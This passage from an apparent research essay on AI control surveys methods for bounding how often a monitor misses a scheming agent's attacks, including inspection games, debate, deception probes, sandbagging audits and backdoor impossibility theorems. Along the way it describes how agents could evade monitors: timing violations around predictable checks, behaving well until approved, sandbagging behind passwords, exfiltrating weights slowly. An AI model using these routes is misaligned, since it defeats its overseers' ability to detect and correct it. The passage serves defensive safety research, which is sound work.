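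Ecologists use the estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs. Each distinct path through the program's code counted as a species. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had come up just once, and the chance had fallen below one in a million.

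None of those inputs had crashed the program. A first crash would count as a new species, so the same figure also estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends this estimate as a measure of the risk that remains after a test has found no errors.

An evaluator could do the same with attacks on a monitor. If a red team produces 200 attacks and 12 kinds appear only once, about 6% of further attacks from the same policy would be of kinds not yet tested. In the example of 1,000 strategies, 100 draws with repeats allowed would include about 91 strategies that came up once, so about 91% of further attacks would be expected to use untested strategies. The evaluator would learn that the test had covered very little, which they couldn't tell just from seeing that the monitor missed nothing.

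The estimate depends on where the samples come from. Böhme notes that the statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Suppose each of the five weak strategies comes up only once in a million draws, and the other 995 are equally common. After 100,000 draws, the tester will have seen each of the 995 about a hundred times, and there is a 61% chance that the tester will have seen none of the five. In that case, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw is something new would be zero, while the true chance is five in a million. This is an excellent forecast of the next random draw, but an agent that knows of a weak strategy doesn't choose its strategy at random.

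A search that learns from its own results also makes past samples less representative of future ones. Böhme's fuzzer built new inputs from earlier ones that had reached new code. Ten minutes into the test, it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3%. Most of the other forecasts were within a percentage point, so a record of accurate forecasts did not rule out this jump. A red team that trains its attacker can expect similar jumps, as Griffin and colleagues' team found after weeks of little progress.

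### Random inspection

Another approach is to randomize the check rather than the attack. Mathematicians have studied this since the 1960s in inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has a reason to break the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists arms control, tax audits and fare evasion among the uses.

Suppose a developer makes a fresh random draw after every run to decide whether an expert examines it. If the expert examines each run with probability *f* and recognises any violation with probability at least *a*, the developer catches a harmful act with probability at least *f* × *a*, whichever run the agent chooses for it. The developer doesn't need to know the agent's strategies or how often it uses each one. Von Stengel assumes that an inspector never misses an inspected violation (*a* = 1), while *Inspection and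 crime prevention* (2013) analyses a game with an imperfect inspector.

If experts examine 5% of runs and recognise 90% of violations, the guaranteed catch rate is 4.5% per run. This gives little protection against an agent that needs only one success. If the agent needs fifty separate harmful runs, the chance of catching at least one is 90%, provided the experts' errors are independent from run to run.

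The agent must also be unable to predict the inspections. In von Stengel's games, the potential violator can see and count them. If a coin toss decides which of two periods gets the only inspection, a violator can wait and violate in the second period only if the first was inspected. This violator succeeds half the time and never risks being caught, even though the inspector covers half the periods. When the penalty for a violation equals the reward, the inspector does best to inspect the first period with a probability of only one third. Deciding randomly and independently whether to inspect each run avoids the problem, because earlier inspections reveal nothing about the next one, but the number of inspections will vary.

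Von Stengel also proves that the inspector can set the best schedule without knowing how many violations the other side plans or what each is worth. The schedule depends on how many periods and inspections are left and on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

Inspection has to continue for as long as the agent is in use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an adversary that behaves exactly like a harmless system until it passes a test. If nobody observes it afterwards and nobody can withdraw the approval, improving the test doesn't help. Suppose at least 95% of harmless systems pass, and a system that passes is approved for 1,000 further tasks, on which the adversary can raise the rate of harmful events from 1% to 50%. The expected number of extra harmful events is then at least 465, whatever statistics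 the tester uses.

Singh obtained a limit by having a monitor keep watching the system after approval and permanently revoke that approval if needed. The number of violations above a chosen reference rate then grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of tasks, whatever the sequence of events. In an experiment, this kind of monitoring cut violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the system carried out no more tasks after losing approval. The guarantee relies on a trusted scorer that records violations correctly.

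The weak point of inspection in general is that the accuracy *a* has to hold for every violation the agent might choose. If the expert is a person or an AI model reading transcripts, *a* is itself a catch rate against an adversary, so the developer still has to estimate one. Random inspection gives a usable bound only if the developer has a separate reason to trust the expert's verdict.

### Checks that catch any wrong answer

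One such reason comes from arithmetic. Multiplying two large matrices (square tables of numbers) is slow, so someone might give the job to an untrusted machine. Freivalds' algorithm checks the answer without repeating the multiplication. Given matrices *A* and *B* and a claimed product *C*, the checker draws a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. The two are always equal if *C* is right, and they differ with probability at least 1/2 if *C* is wrong.

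If *C* has a single wrong entry, in column *j*, the error changes *Cr* only when the *j*th number in *r* is 1, which happens half the time. Several errors in the same row can cancel out for one value of that number but not both, so the chance of missing them is still at most 1/2. Each test with a new *r* halves this limit, so after 20 tests it is 1 in 1,048,576. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes about a trillion multiplications, while the 20 tests take at most about six billion.

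In Freivalds' check, the checker needs no information about how the machine goes wrong, because the probability of catching an error comes from the random draw of *r* and holds for each wrong answer. The tester's probability for the 1,000 strategies came from a random draw of strategies, so it no longer applied once the agent chose its own. The checker only has to keep *r* secret until the machine has handed over *C*, because a machine that knew *r* in advance could choose an error that passes the test.

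Interactive proofs extend this idea to much harder problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes them as exchanges of messages in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. An honest prover succeeds if the statement is true, but if it is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that such proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size, even if solving it would take astronomically long. The prover may have unlimited computing power, so a capability gap doesn't weaken the guarantee.

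But the theorem applies only to a computation with an exact mathematical description, and whether a contract protects a client is partly a matter of human judgment. The theory represents such judgment as an oracle, a box with hidden workings that answers questions. The classical theorems do not carry over to computations that consult an oracle, as *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also notes, and no proof system can cover all such computations. This is because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the verifier has to check every oracle answer if the result depends on all of them being right.

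Chen and colleagues therefore restrict one of their protocols to robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. To reach a false result, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so random spot checks can find a false one. If the fraction is 1%, about 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding one, even if the computation used a million answers. The full protocol also has to stop the prover from changing its answers once the verifier has chosen what to check. It is reasonable to require robustness when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake can overturn is unreliable.

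### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, which adds a second AI model to argue against the first. One model supports a claim with smaller claims, the other picks one of these to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge the disputed claim directly. In theory, debate covers the same range of problems as interactive proofs, and this theorem still holds when the computation consults human judgment.

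The original theorem assumed that the honest debater had an unrealistic amount of computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a moderate number of computing steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one model reports a probability for each step of a computation, and a cross-examiner can stop at any step and dispute its probability. The judge rules on that step alone, so it can oversee a computation that it could never carry out itself.

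A dishonest debater may still be able to build an obfuscated argument, a false case whose flaw is too hard for the honest side to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proves a guarantee for claims that can be divided into supporting claims so that small errors in those do not overturn the conclusion. That guarantee holds on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves one that holds for each question separately.

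The running example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the first debater, Alice, reports that 66 support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If Alice had reported only 50 supporting papers, a single error could reverse the result, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let the opponent object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses.

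Li and colleagues generalise the quarter to 1/ρ, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. Over *d* levels of argument, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρ^*d*. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 repeated debates would expose a false claim with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking the whole bottom level would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

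These guarantees depend on assumptions about the debaters. Chen and colleagues list three that may not be realistic: the two models have the right incentives, they have equal computing abilities, and one of them is truthful. The theorems also depend on the judge answering correctly on the final small claims, so the guarantees don't hold if people can't judge those claims reliably.

### Where an ordinary monitor differs

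Random inspection, Freivalds' check and debate all depend on an exact definition of a violation, a random choice that the opponent can't predict, and a verdict whose accuracy doesn't depend on the opponent's skill. For example, whether a number in a matrix is wrong doesn't depend on how capable the machine that produced it is. Sabotage has no exact definition, and a more skilled agent may be better at making a harmful act look like ordinary work.

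Running a monitor many times on one transcript doesn't supply the missing guarantee, because repetition removes only the part of the monitor's error that comes from its own random variation. Running Freivalds' check twenty times works because each run has at least an even chance of exposing any error. If the monitor always misses one of the five weak strategies, running it twenty times won't help.

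Some harms can be defined exactly, such as the removal of the hardware-key rule. A program that checks the configuration after each run will catch every removal that is still in place, whatever plan led to it, as long as it reads the true configuration. The GPT-5.4 monitor missed most of the edited transcripts of that removal. A developer should use such checks wherever possible and rely on the monitor only for harms that nobody can define so precisely. The uncertain catch rate then applies to fewer kinds of harm, though they are probably the harder ones.

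### What the impossibility theorems prove

Cryptographers have also proved negative results. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor, so that a slight change to any application can get it approved. The bank tests the model on a random sample of applications and finds nothing wrong, because the sample almost never includes altered applications.

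Goldwasser and colleagues prove that more thorough testing wouldn't help. Their first theorem holds for any model if secure digital signatures exist. It shows that someone who can only query the model, and lacks the secret key, cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. Their second theorem holds for two simple types of network if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. It shows that even testers who can read the weights and the training data have no efficient way to tell an altered network from a clean one.

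A monitor from an untrusted supplier could have a backdoor of the first type. Its measured catch rate would then match the clean monitor's, and no feasible number of test attacks would reveal the difference. But the theorems are about backdoors that someone planted deliberately while controlling the training, and they give no reason to think ordinary training creates such a flaw by accident. They also concern detecting a backdoor before anyone uses it. If an agent's backdoor leads it to delete a database, the deletion may still appear in the transcript, where a monitor can flag it.

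Goldwasser and colleagues discuss remedies that don't require finding the backdoor. One adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can disable a backdoor that depends on slight changes to the input. The defender has to know roughly how large those changes are. Here too, a guarantee depends on randomness that the attacker can't anticipate, because one who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

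In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters that screen a model's prompts or outputs. They prove that, for some models and sources of harmful prompts, any prompt filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish the harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are encrypted messages that take a set amount of computing to open, which the model can do but the filter can't. Two further theorems extend the result to filters with any feasible amount of computing, provided the model cooperates with the malicious user.

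Their theorem about outputs holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, there exist a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs.

These theorems state only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one they construct for prompts behaves in a contrived way. The measure of harm in the theorem about outputs is just as artificial, because it depends on the solution to a puzzle that no filter has time to solve. No one has to solve a puzzle to establish that copying a model's weights to an outside server is harmful. A monitor of agents also reads tool calls and their results, which the filters in the theorems don't receive. Ball and colleagues reply that flaws that seemed artificial have been exploited before, as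 in 2016, when someone used one to steal over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts.

None of these theorems gives a catch rate for an actual monitor. They would all still be true if a monitor could catch 99% of everything a particular agent would ever attempt. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no one can guarantee that a monitor with a given amount of computing power will catch a given share of attacks whatever the agent and however harm is defined. A bound has to include assumptions about the agent or the harm. How much a less capable monitor misses in practice has to be measured, which a later section covers.

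*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further and argues that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. It cites audits that found gaps in deployed systems, and studies in which monitoring became less reliable once agents knew about it. These are good reasons to doubt the monitors tested so far, but they don't show that every monitor must fail.

### Limiting what the agent can do

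If the developer can't list every strategy, it can try restricting the AI's permissions. Taking away a permission removes every strategy that needs it, including those nobody has thought of.

*ConfGuard* describes a system for maintenance decisions that carries out only actions a separate policy has already endorsed for the machine's condition. Text that an attacker plants in the agent's inputs therefore cannot change the decision, whichever language model produces the plan. The paper reports a success rate of zero for this attack and adds that, because the result holds by construction, "there is no attack rate to measure". Planted text can still corrupt parts of the output that the list of endorsed actions does not govern.

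For a more general agent, a developer can look for a step that every strategy for causing a given harm must include. To steal a model's weights over a network, for example, an agent has to send them out. If the weights take up a terabyte and the network allows one gigabyte of outgoing data a day, the theft takes 1,000 days, or 100 if the agent can compress the weights to a tenth of their size. Either way, the monitor and people checking the traffic have many chances to notice it. This bound holds only if the agent can't get around the limit, so the developer has to enforce it with equipment the agent can't alter and make sure no other connection exists.

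The drawback is that this limits useful work. An agent that does AI research has to write and run code, and it's hard to name a step that all subtle sabotage of research requires, other than the research itself. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* adds that arguments based on missing permissions get weaker as agents become more autonomous, since an agent might acquire a permission that nobody meant to give it. Showing that the developer hasn't granted a permission is much weaker evidence than showing that the agent has no way to obtain it.

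### Evidence that the agent lacks an ability

An inability argument is the claim that an AI system could not cause some harm even if nobody tried to stop it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* reported in 2024 that developers mainly relied on such arguments to show that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. Suppose every strategy of a certain type requires long planning without any written reasoning. If the agent can't plan that way, the monitor's miss rate on those strategies doesn't matter.

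Developers still use this reasoning. A main claim of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model could not undermine the company's assessment of its alignment, and the evidence includes the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. In another risk report from early 2026, Anthropic also claims that its models have limited ability to reason opaquely and to complete long software tasks, and considers whether sandbagging could make these abilities look weaker than they are. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview examines the model's ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. A developer has to repeat such assessments for each new model, because it may have abilities that the previous one lacked.

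The argument needs a complete list of the abilities that could lead to the harm. Compiling that list is a milder version of the problem of unknown strategies, because many strategies depend on the same few abilities. Each ability on the list then needs a test that resembles real use closely enough for the model's failure to be informative. The testers also have to bring out the model's full ability, which is difficult if the model might be sandbagging.

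*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* considers several ways to rule out that a model is feigning inability. One is to train the model on examples of excellent performance. If it then does well on those tasks, it should find it very hard to feign inability on new tasks from exactly the same source. This assumes that the model can't resist the training and that the examples are at least as good as its own best work. The method is also less reliable for tasks with many steps, because the model's earlier actions soon take it into situations unlike those in the examples.

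Testers can also evaluate a series of models at small, regular increases in general ability and treat an unexpected drop in performance as a warning sign. Or they can monitor the model's reasoning during the test for signs that it intends to underperform. But that requires a monitor whose catch rate against this model is already known, so using it to establish the same monitor's catch rate would be circular.

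Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a limit on what behavioural tests can show. The theory describes a model by which inputs it can tell apart, since it must tell them apart to do any task that depends on the difference. A model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws, and that knows how the evaluator sees things, can respond exactly as if it drew no finer ones. Good results therefore establish a minimum for what the model can distinguish, but no behavioural result establishes a maximum, however much effort goes into questioning the model. Mahran concludes that a safety case which infers inability from behaviour alone must assume that the model cooperated.

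The theorem covers what a model's perception would allow, but not whether any given model has the skill to imitate a weaker one without mistakes. A capable enough evaluator can detect imperfect imitation. The basic theorem also doesn't cover training the model on the task, as described above, because training changes the weights and the theorem treats the result as a different model. Evidence from the model's internals, discussed in the next section, may also help.

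Doubt about an inability claim raises the upper bound on the miss rate. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that an agent cannot carry out any strategy outside a certain set, and has shown that the monitor misses at most 2% of attempts with any strategy inside it. If the claim is wrong, the miss rate could be as high as 100%, so the upper bound is 5% plus 95% of 2%, or 6.9%. A monitor that caught every attempt inside the set would lower the bound only to 5%. Raising confidence in the inability claim to 99%, with the original monitor, would lower it to just under 3%.

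## What reading the model's internals adds

A monitor that reads transcripts has access only to what an agent writes and does, so its performance on tested strategies may be a poor predictor of its performance on untested ones. If every harmful plan produced the same pattern inside the agent's model, a detector for that pattern would also catch plans that nobody has tested. This possibility is one reason to pursue interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between input and output.

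In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues for reading a model's internals because its outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when testers are looking for deceit. He compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. His goal is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie. He says better interpretability could also help set bounds on a system's possible errors. Such a scan was still far off, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features (internal patterns that stand for concepts) in a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may have a billion.

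Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied the same year in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Nanda grants that a model's thoughts are probably harder to fake than its words. But the tools for reading those thoughts make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't rule it out. Nanda doesn't expect studying either internals or behaviour to give high reliability, such as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, against a superintelligent system. Nanda originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but later added a correction because Amodei's essay doesn't explicitly claim that.

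Researchers who design control evaluations are further from Amodei's view. One of them, commenting on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, called the emphasis on interpretability unreasonable. The researcher wrote that evidence from internals might not convince other people, and that it doesn't obviously help a developer who wants to use a model already known to be scheming. On this view, a developer doesn't need to explain the agent's thoughts if the monitor and the environment would stop it even when it tried its hardest. That argument depends on the red team finding the strategies that matter, whereas the argument for using internals depends on those strategies sharing an internal feature that someone can detect.

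Both sides have since become more practical. In December 2025, Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* described how the DeepMind team had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and turned to work it could test on concrete tasks. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours about becoming "a big convert to probes", simple detectors that read a model's internals. Nanda no longer expects interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for AISI and concluded that such methods are a promising backstop but too immature to replace other oversight if it weakens. Developers were already starting to use probes in production.

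### How a linear probe works

A model turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers, which each layer of the model then updates. These numbers are the activations. In Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, each list has 4,096 of them. A linear probe gives the list a score:

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer and one token, *w* is a list of 4,096 weights, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

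To find the direction, researchers run the model on examples labelled honest or deceptive and record the activations. They then adjust the direction's weights, without changing the model, until the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an early probe of this kind in 2025. They instructed a model to be either honest or deceptive, followed the instruction with part of a simple factual statement, and trained the probe on the last five tokens. They scored each new answer by averaging the probe's output over its tokens. They set the threshold at a score that only 1% of ordinary chat answers should exceed.

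Other probes use a follow-up question. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, ask the agent after each step whether it did anything the user hadn't asked for. They fill in "No" as its answer, then "Yes", take a probe score for each, and subtract one score from the other. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out.

### Catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate

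Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a catch rate of at least 96% at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of single tokens, although the original paper described using averages over whole answers. Correcting the threshold lowered the catch rate on a set of role-playing prompts from 96% to 73.2%.

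Cooney and colleagues then tested probes on 13 models they had trained to lie. Each model had a secret and denied it when asked. For example, one used feminine endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender in another conversation. The early probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its catch rate and the share of honest answers it passes, had a median of 0.85 on models told to lie. On the models trained to lie, it was 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. If the probe still flagged 1% of honest answers, its catch rates would be 71% and 5%. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still contained some information about lying that was lost when the threshold was applied.

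Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results in October 2026. They trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts, mostly artificial conversations, and tested them on agents doing office and computing tasks from SHADE-Arena. In half the runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The table shows the share of harmful steps caught by their EFC probe, which reads several layers and tokens together, and by GPT-6.1 Sol, used as a text monitor that had no access to the agent's reasoning.

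| Agent | EFC probe, 1% false alarms | Sol, 1% | EFC probe, 5% | Sol, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | No usable threshold | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 29.1% | No usable threshold | 72.1% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

Part of the probe's advantage at a 1% false alarm rate comes from its finer scores. Sol often gave harmless steps the maximum score of 100, so on two agents no threshold could keep its false alarms to 1%. With 5% allowed, Sol caught more than the probe on those Nemotron runs and on Kimi K3. Sol's figures also count a step as flagged if its provider blocked the request.

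The best type of probe varied by agent. A set of plain linear probes caught 45.6% of harmful steps on Nemotron-3 Ultra, more than the EFC probe, but only 16.4% on Kimi K3. A developer would need harmful examples from the monitored agent to choose a probe.

Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the harmless steps of the test itself, so the false-alarm rate on other work may differ. Their rates are also per step, and the Qwen runs averaged 31 steps. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, 27% of harmless runs of that length would contain at least one.

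Here too, a probe can have a high AUROC and a poor catch rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and only 18.9% at 1%. The runs came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the transcripts. Such a probe functions as another text monitor, since it has no access to anything that Gemini left out of the transcripts.

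### The auditing game

Probes can also help an auditor find out whether a whole model is hiding something. AISI tested this with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI in December 2025. In their study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a blue team had to identify which of five models were underperforming on purpose. This matters for estimating a catch rate because an attacker that holds back makes the monitor look better than it is.

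A red team of three or four people prepared the five models. Two of the models were sandbaggers, which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the ability was there. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to provoke false alarms. The blue team, of the same size, didn't know which models were which. It had 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could not train the models, and 80 in the second, when it could. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each benign model, and support its accusations with readable evidence.

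In the first phase, the blue team classified one model correctly and named a sandbagger as the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase, it classified two correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model benign. However, the rules for winning probably encouraged overconfident answers.

The study covered ten methods, three of which the researchers tried only after the game.

| Kind | Method | Usefulness |
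|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Reading transcripts | Misleading |
| | Prompting for better performance | Misleading |
| | Having the model write the user's messages | Little or none |
| Internals | Probes for deception | Partial |
| | Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Partial |
| | Adding noise to the model's weights (after the game) | Partial |
| | Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features (after the game) | Unclear |
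| Training | One correct answer from the same test | High |
| | A correct answer from another test | Partial |
| | Training the model not to refuse | None |

Deception probes would have improved the blue team's answers in the first phase. One sandbagger's probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team couldn't establish what the probes had learned, and largely set them aside. The probes didn't work on the other sandbagger, which the team noticed because the scores didn't rise when it told the model to underperform. One benign model looked suspicious only when the team compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, and no longer did with a larger set.

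Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers on the tests where they had underperformed. It sometimes improved benign models too, by 10 percentage points in one case, which made it less useful for telling them apart from sandbaggers. This matters less when measuring a catch rate, because the attacker has to perform at its best whether or not it was holding back before. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

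They also state that the game gives no quantitative guarantee. Even for a method that caught both sandbaggers, the formula for zero misses gives an upper limit of 78% on the miss rate. The rules barred the red team from training models against detectors that read internals, so the game didn't test probes against models trained to evade them.

### What has to be true inside the model

A tester can set a probe's threshold using harmless transcripts alone, but finding the probe's direction and measuring its catch rate both require examples of deception, which are as scarce for probes as for other monitors. Cooney and colleagues point out that to label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes otherwise, which is already a kind of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method can detect. If half of all lies are of this sort, and a probe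 catches 90% of them but 20% of the rest, the measured catch rate would be 90% while the true rate would be 55%.

In their own results, for example, a judge that read the model's chain of thought did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. They attribute this partly to having kept only lies that showed in the chain of thought.

A probe can catch untested behaviour only if the model represents that behaviour as false or unwanted when it acts. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two harmful models, a liar and a fanatic that doesn't regard its conduct as wrong. The probes detected the liar 96–100% of the time, but the fanatic may have nothing to conceal, so a probe for lying may miss it.

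A probe's catch rate can vary between conversations even with the same model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the denials with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. An auditor who spoke to the model only as a free customer would therefore have found no sign of the steering. The researchers suggest that the persona active with free customers may not "believe" that it has the goal.

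The mark must also be similar in tested and untested cases. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general probe raised the AUROC by only 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose the probes after seeing the results. A developer would have to know the type of deception beforehand, which brings back the problem of unknown strategies. Smith and colleagues also warn that planned and reflexive deception may have little in common inside a model.

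Training examples have to separate deception from whatever tends to accompany it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes on models playing characters with false beliefs. The probes differed mainly in their training data, which can lead a probe to learn an unrelated concept that accompanies lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors in earlier work often failed on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, which is when reading internals would be most valuable.

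Further training can also move or weaken the mark in the agent's internals. Cooney and colleagues' own probe, which is applied to the model's answer to "did you lie?", had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep a secret about the user's gender. It did worse when the model had been trained to behave this way instead.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Another approach tries to estimate the chance that a model produces a given output on inputs from a known distribution, without waiting for the output to appear. It is meant for outputs so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never show them. If the chance is one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once. Wu and Hilton (2024) started this work with small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

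One family of methods, called importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the output and then corrects for having searched. Suppose a single phrase triggers the output and makes up one in a billion ordinary inputs. If the search produces the phrase half the time, the phrase appears 500 million times as often as it does in ordinary inputs, so each occurrence counts as one 500-millionth. The average is then one in a billion, which matches the true rate. On two small models, the two versions of this technique had average errors between 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 6.5 and 6.9 for a constant guess.

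If the search misses a phrase that triggers the output, the estimate leaves that phrase out. An incomplete search therefore gives an estimate that is too low on average, so it can't be relied on as an upper bound on risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, the search often finds no trigger and the estimate is zero.

In the other family of methods, a tester records activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of it lies in the region that would produce the output. For example, if the output requires a value six standard deviations above the average and the values follow a bell curve, the probability is about one in a billion. The tester doesn't have to find an input that triggers the output. But the estimate depends on the shape of the distribution far beyond the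 recorded data, and real activations take extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. In the 2026 tests, the resulting errors were mostly overestimates of how often rare events occur.

The 2026 paper also breaks the event into stages. If one input in ten reaches the first level of some score, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through nine levels, then one input in a billion reaches the ninth. Each stage is common enough to sample, provided the score rises gradually towards the event. If only one exact phrase triggers a flaw, the score might not rise gradually.

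These methods could in principle estimate the chance that an agent does something harmful and its monitor fails to flag it. That is close to the quantity that Griffin and colleagues can't sample. The estimate would require a mathematical description of everything the agent might encounter in use and a program that recognises harm. The published work concerns far simpler events.

### A bound or further evidence

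Suppose that, for every harmful strategy, a probe's average score is at least three standard deviations above the threshold. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, then limits the miss rate to 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, whichever strategy the agent chooses. At ten standard deviations, the limit is just under 1%. But nobody can show that the assumption holds for every strategy. Tests can confirm it only for the strategies they include, and researchers don't understand models well enough to derive it from their workings. Amodei's scan would have to supply that knowledge. In the discussion of Nanda's post, one participant knew of no interpretability explanation that accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

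Probes provide evidence that ordinary control evaluations lack. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs mostly on simple conversations, and the probes still caught sabotage by agents working over many steps. This is some evidence that different kinds of misconduct share an internal feature that probes can detect. Performance was still improving with the largest training set. But the agents were explicitly instructed to carry out the side task, so the probes may partly have detected a conflict with those instructions. An agent pursuing its own goal would not have such instructions.

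For now, a probe is most practical alongside a text monitor, because it may catch different attacks. If the monitor misses 20% of attacks, the probe misses 27%, and their errors are independent, only 5.4% of attacks get past both. If the probe misses every attack the monitor misses, adding it leaves the miss rate at 20%. A tester can measure the overlap by running both on the same attacks, and should also count their combined false alarms. The combined catch rate covers only those attacks, so it sets no upper limit on how often an agent with another strategy would get past both.

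## Estimating the rate when the agent is more capable than the monitor

A measured catch rate applies only to the agent and monitor tested, and developers replace their agents every few months. The monitor is often the weaker model, because it has to read everything the agent does and a large model is expensive to run. Developers may also have better reasons to trust an older model. The cryptographic theorems on weaker filters rule out a guarantee that holds for every agent. To learn how the catch rate changes as the capability gap between agent and monitor widens, researchers have to measure it for many pairs of models and extrapolate the trend.

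### Measuring the gap

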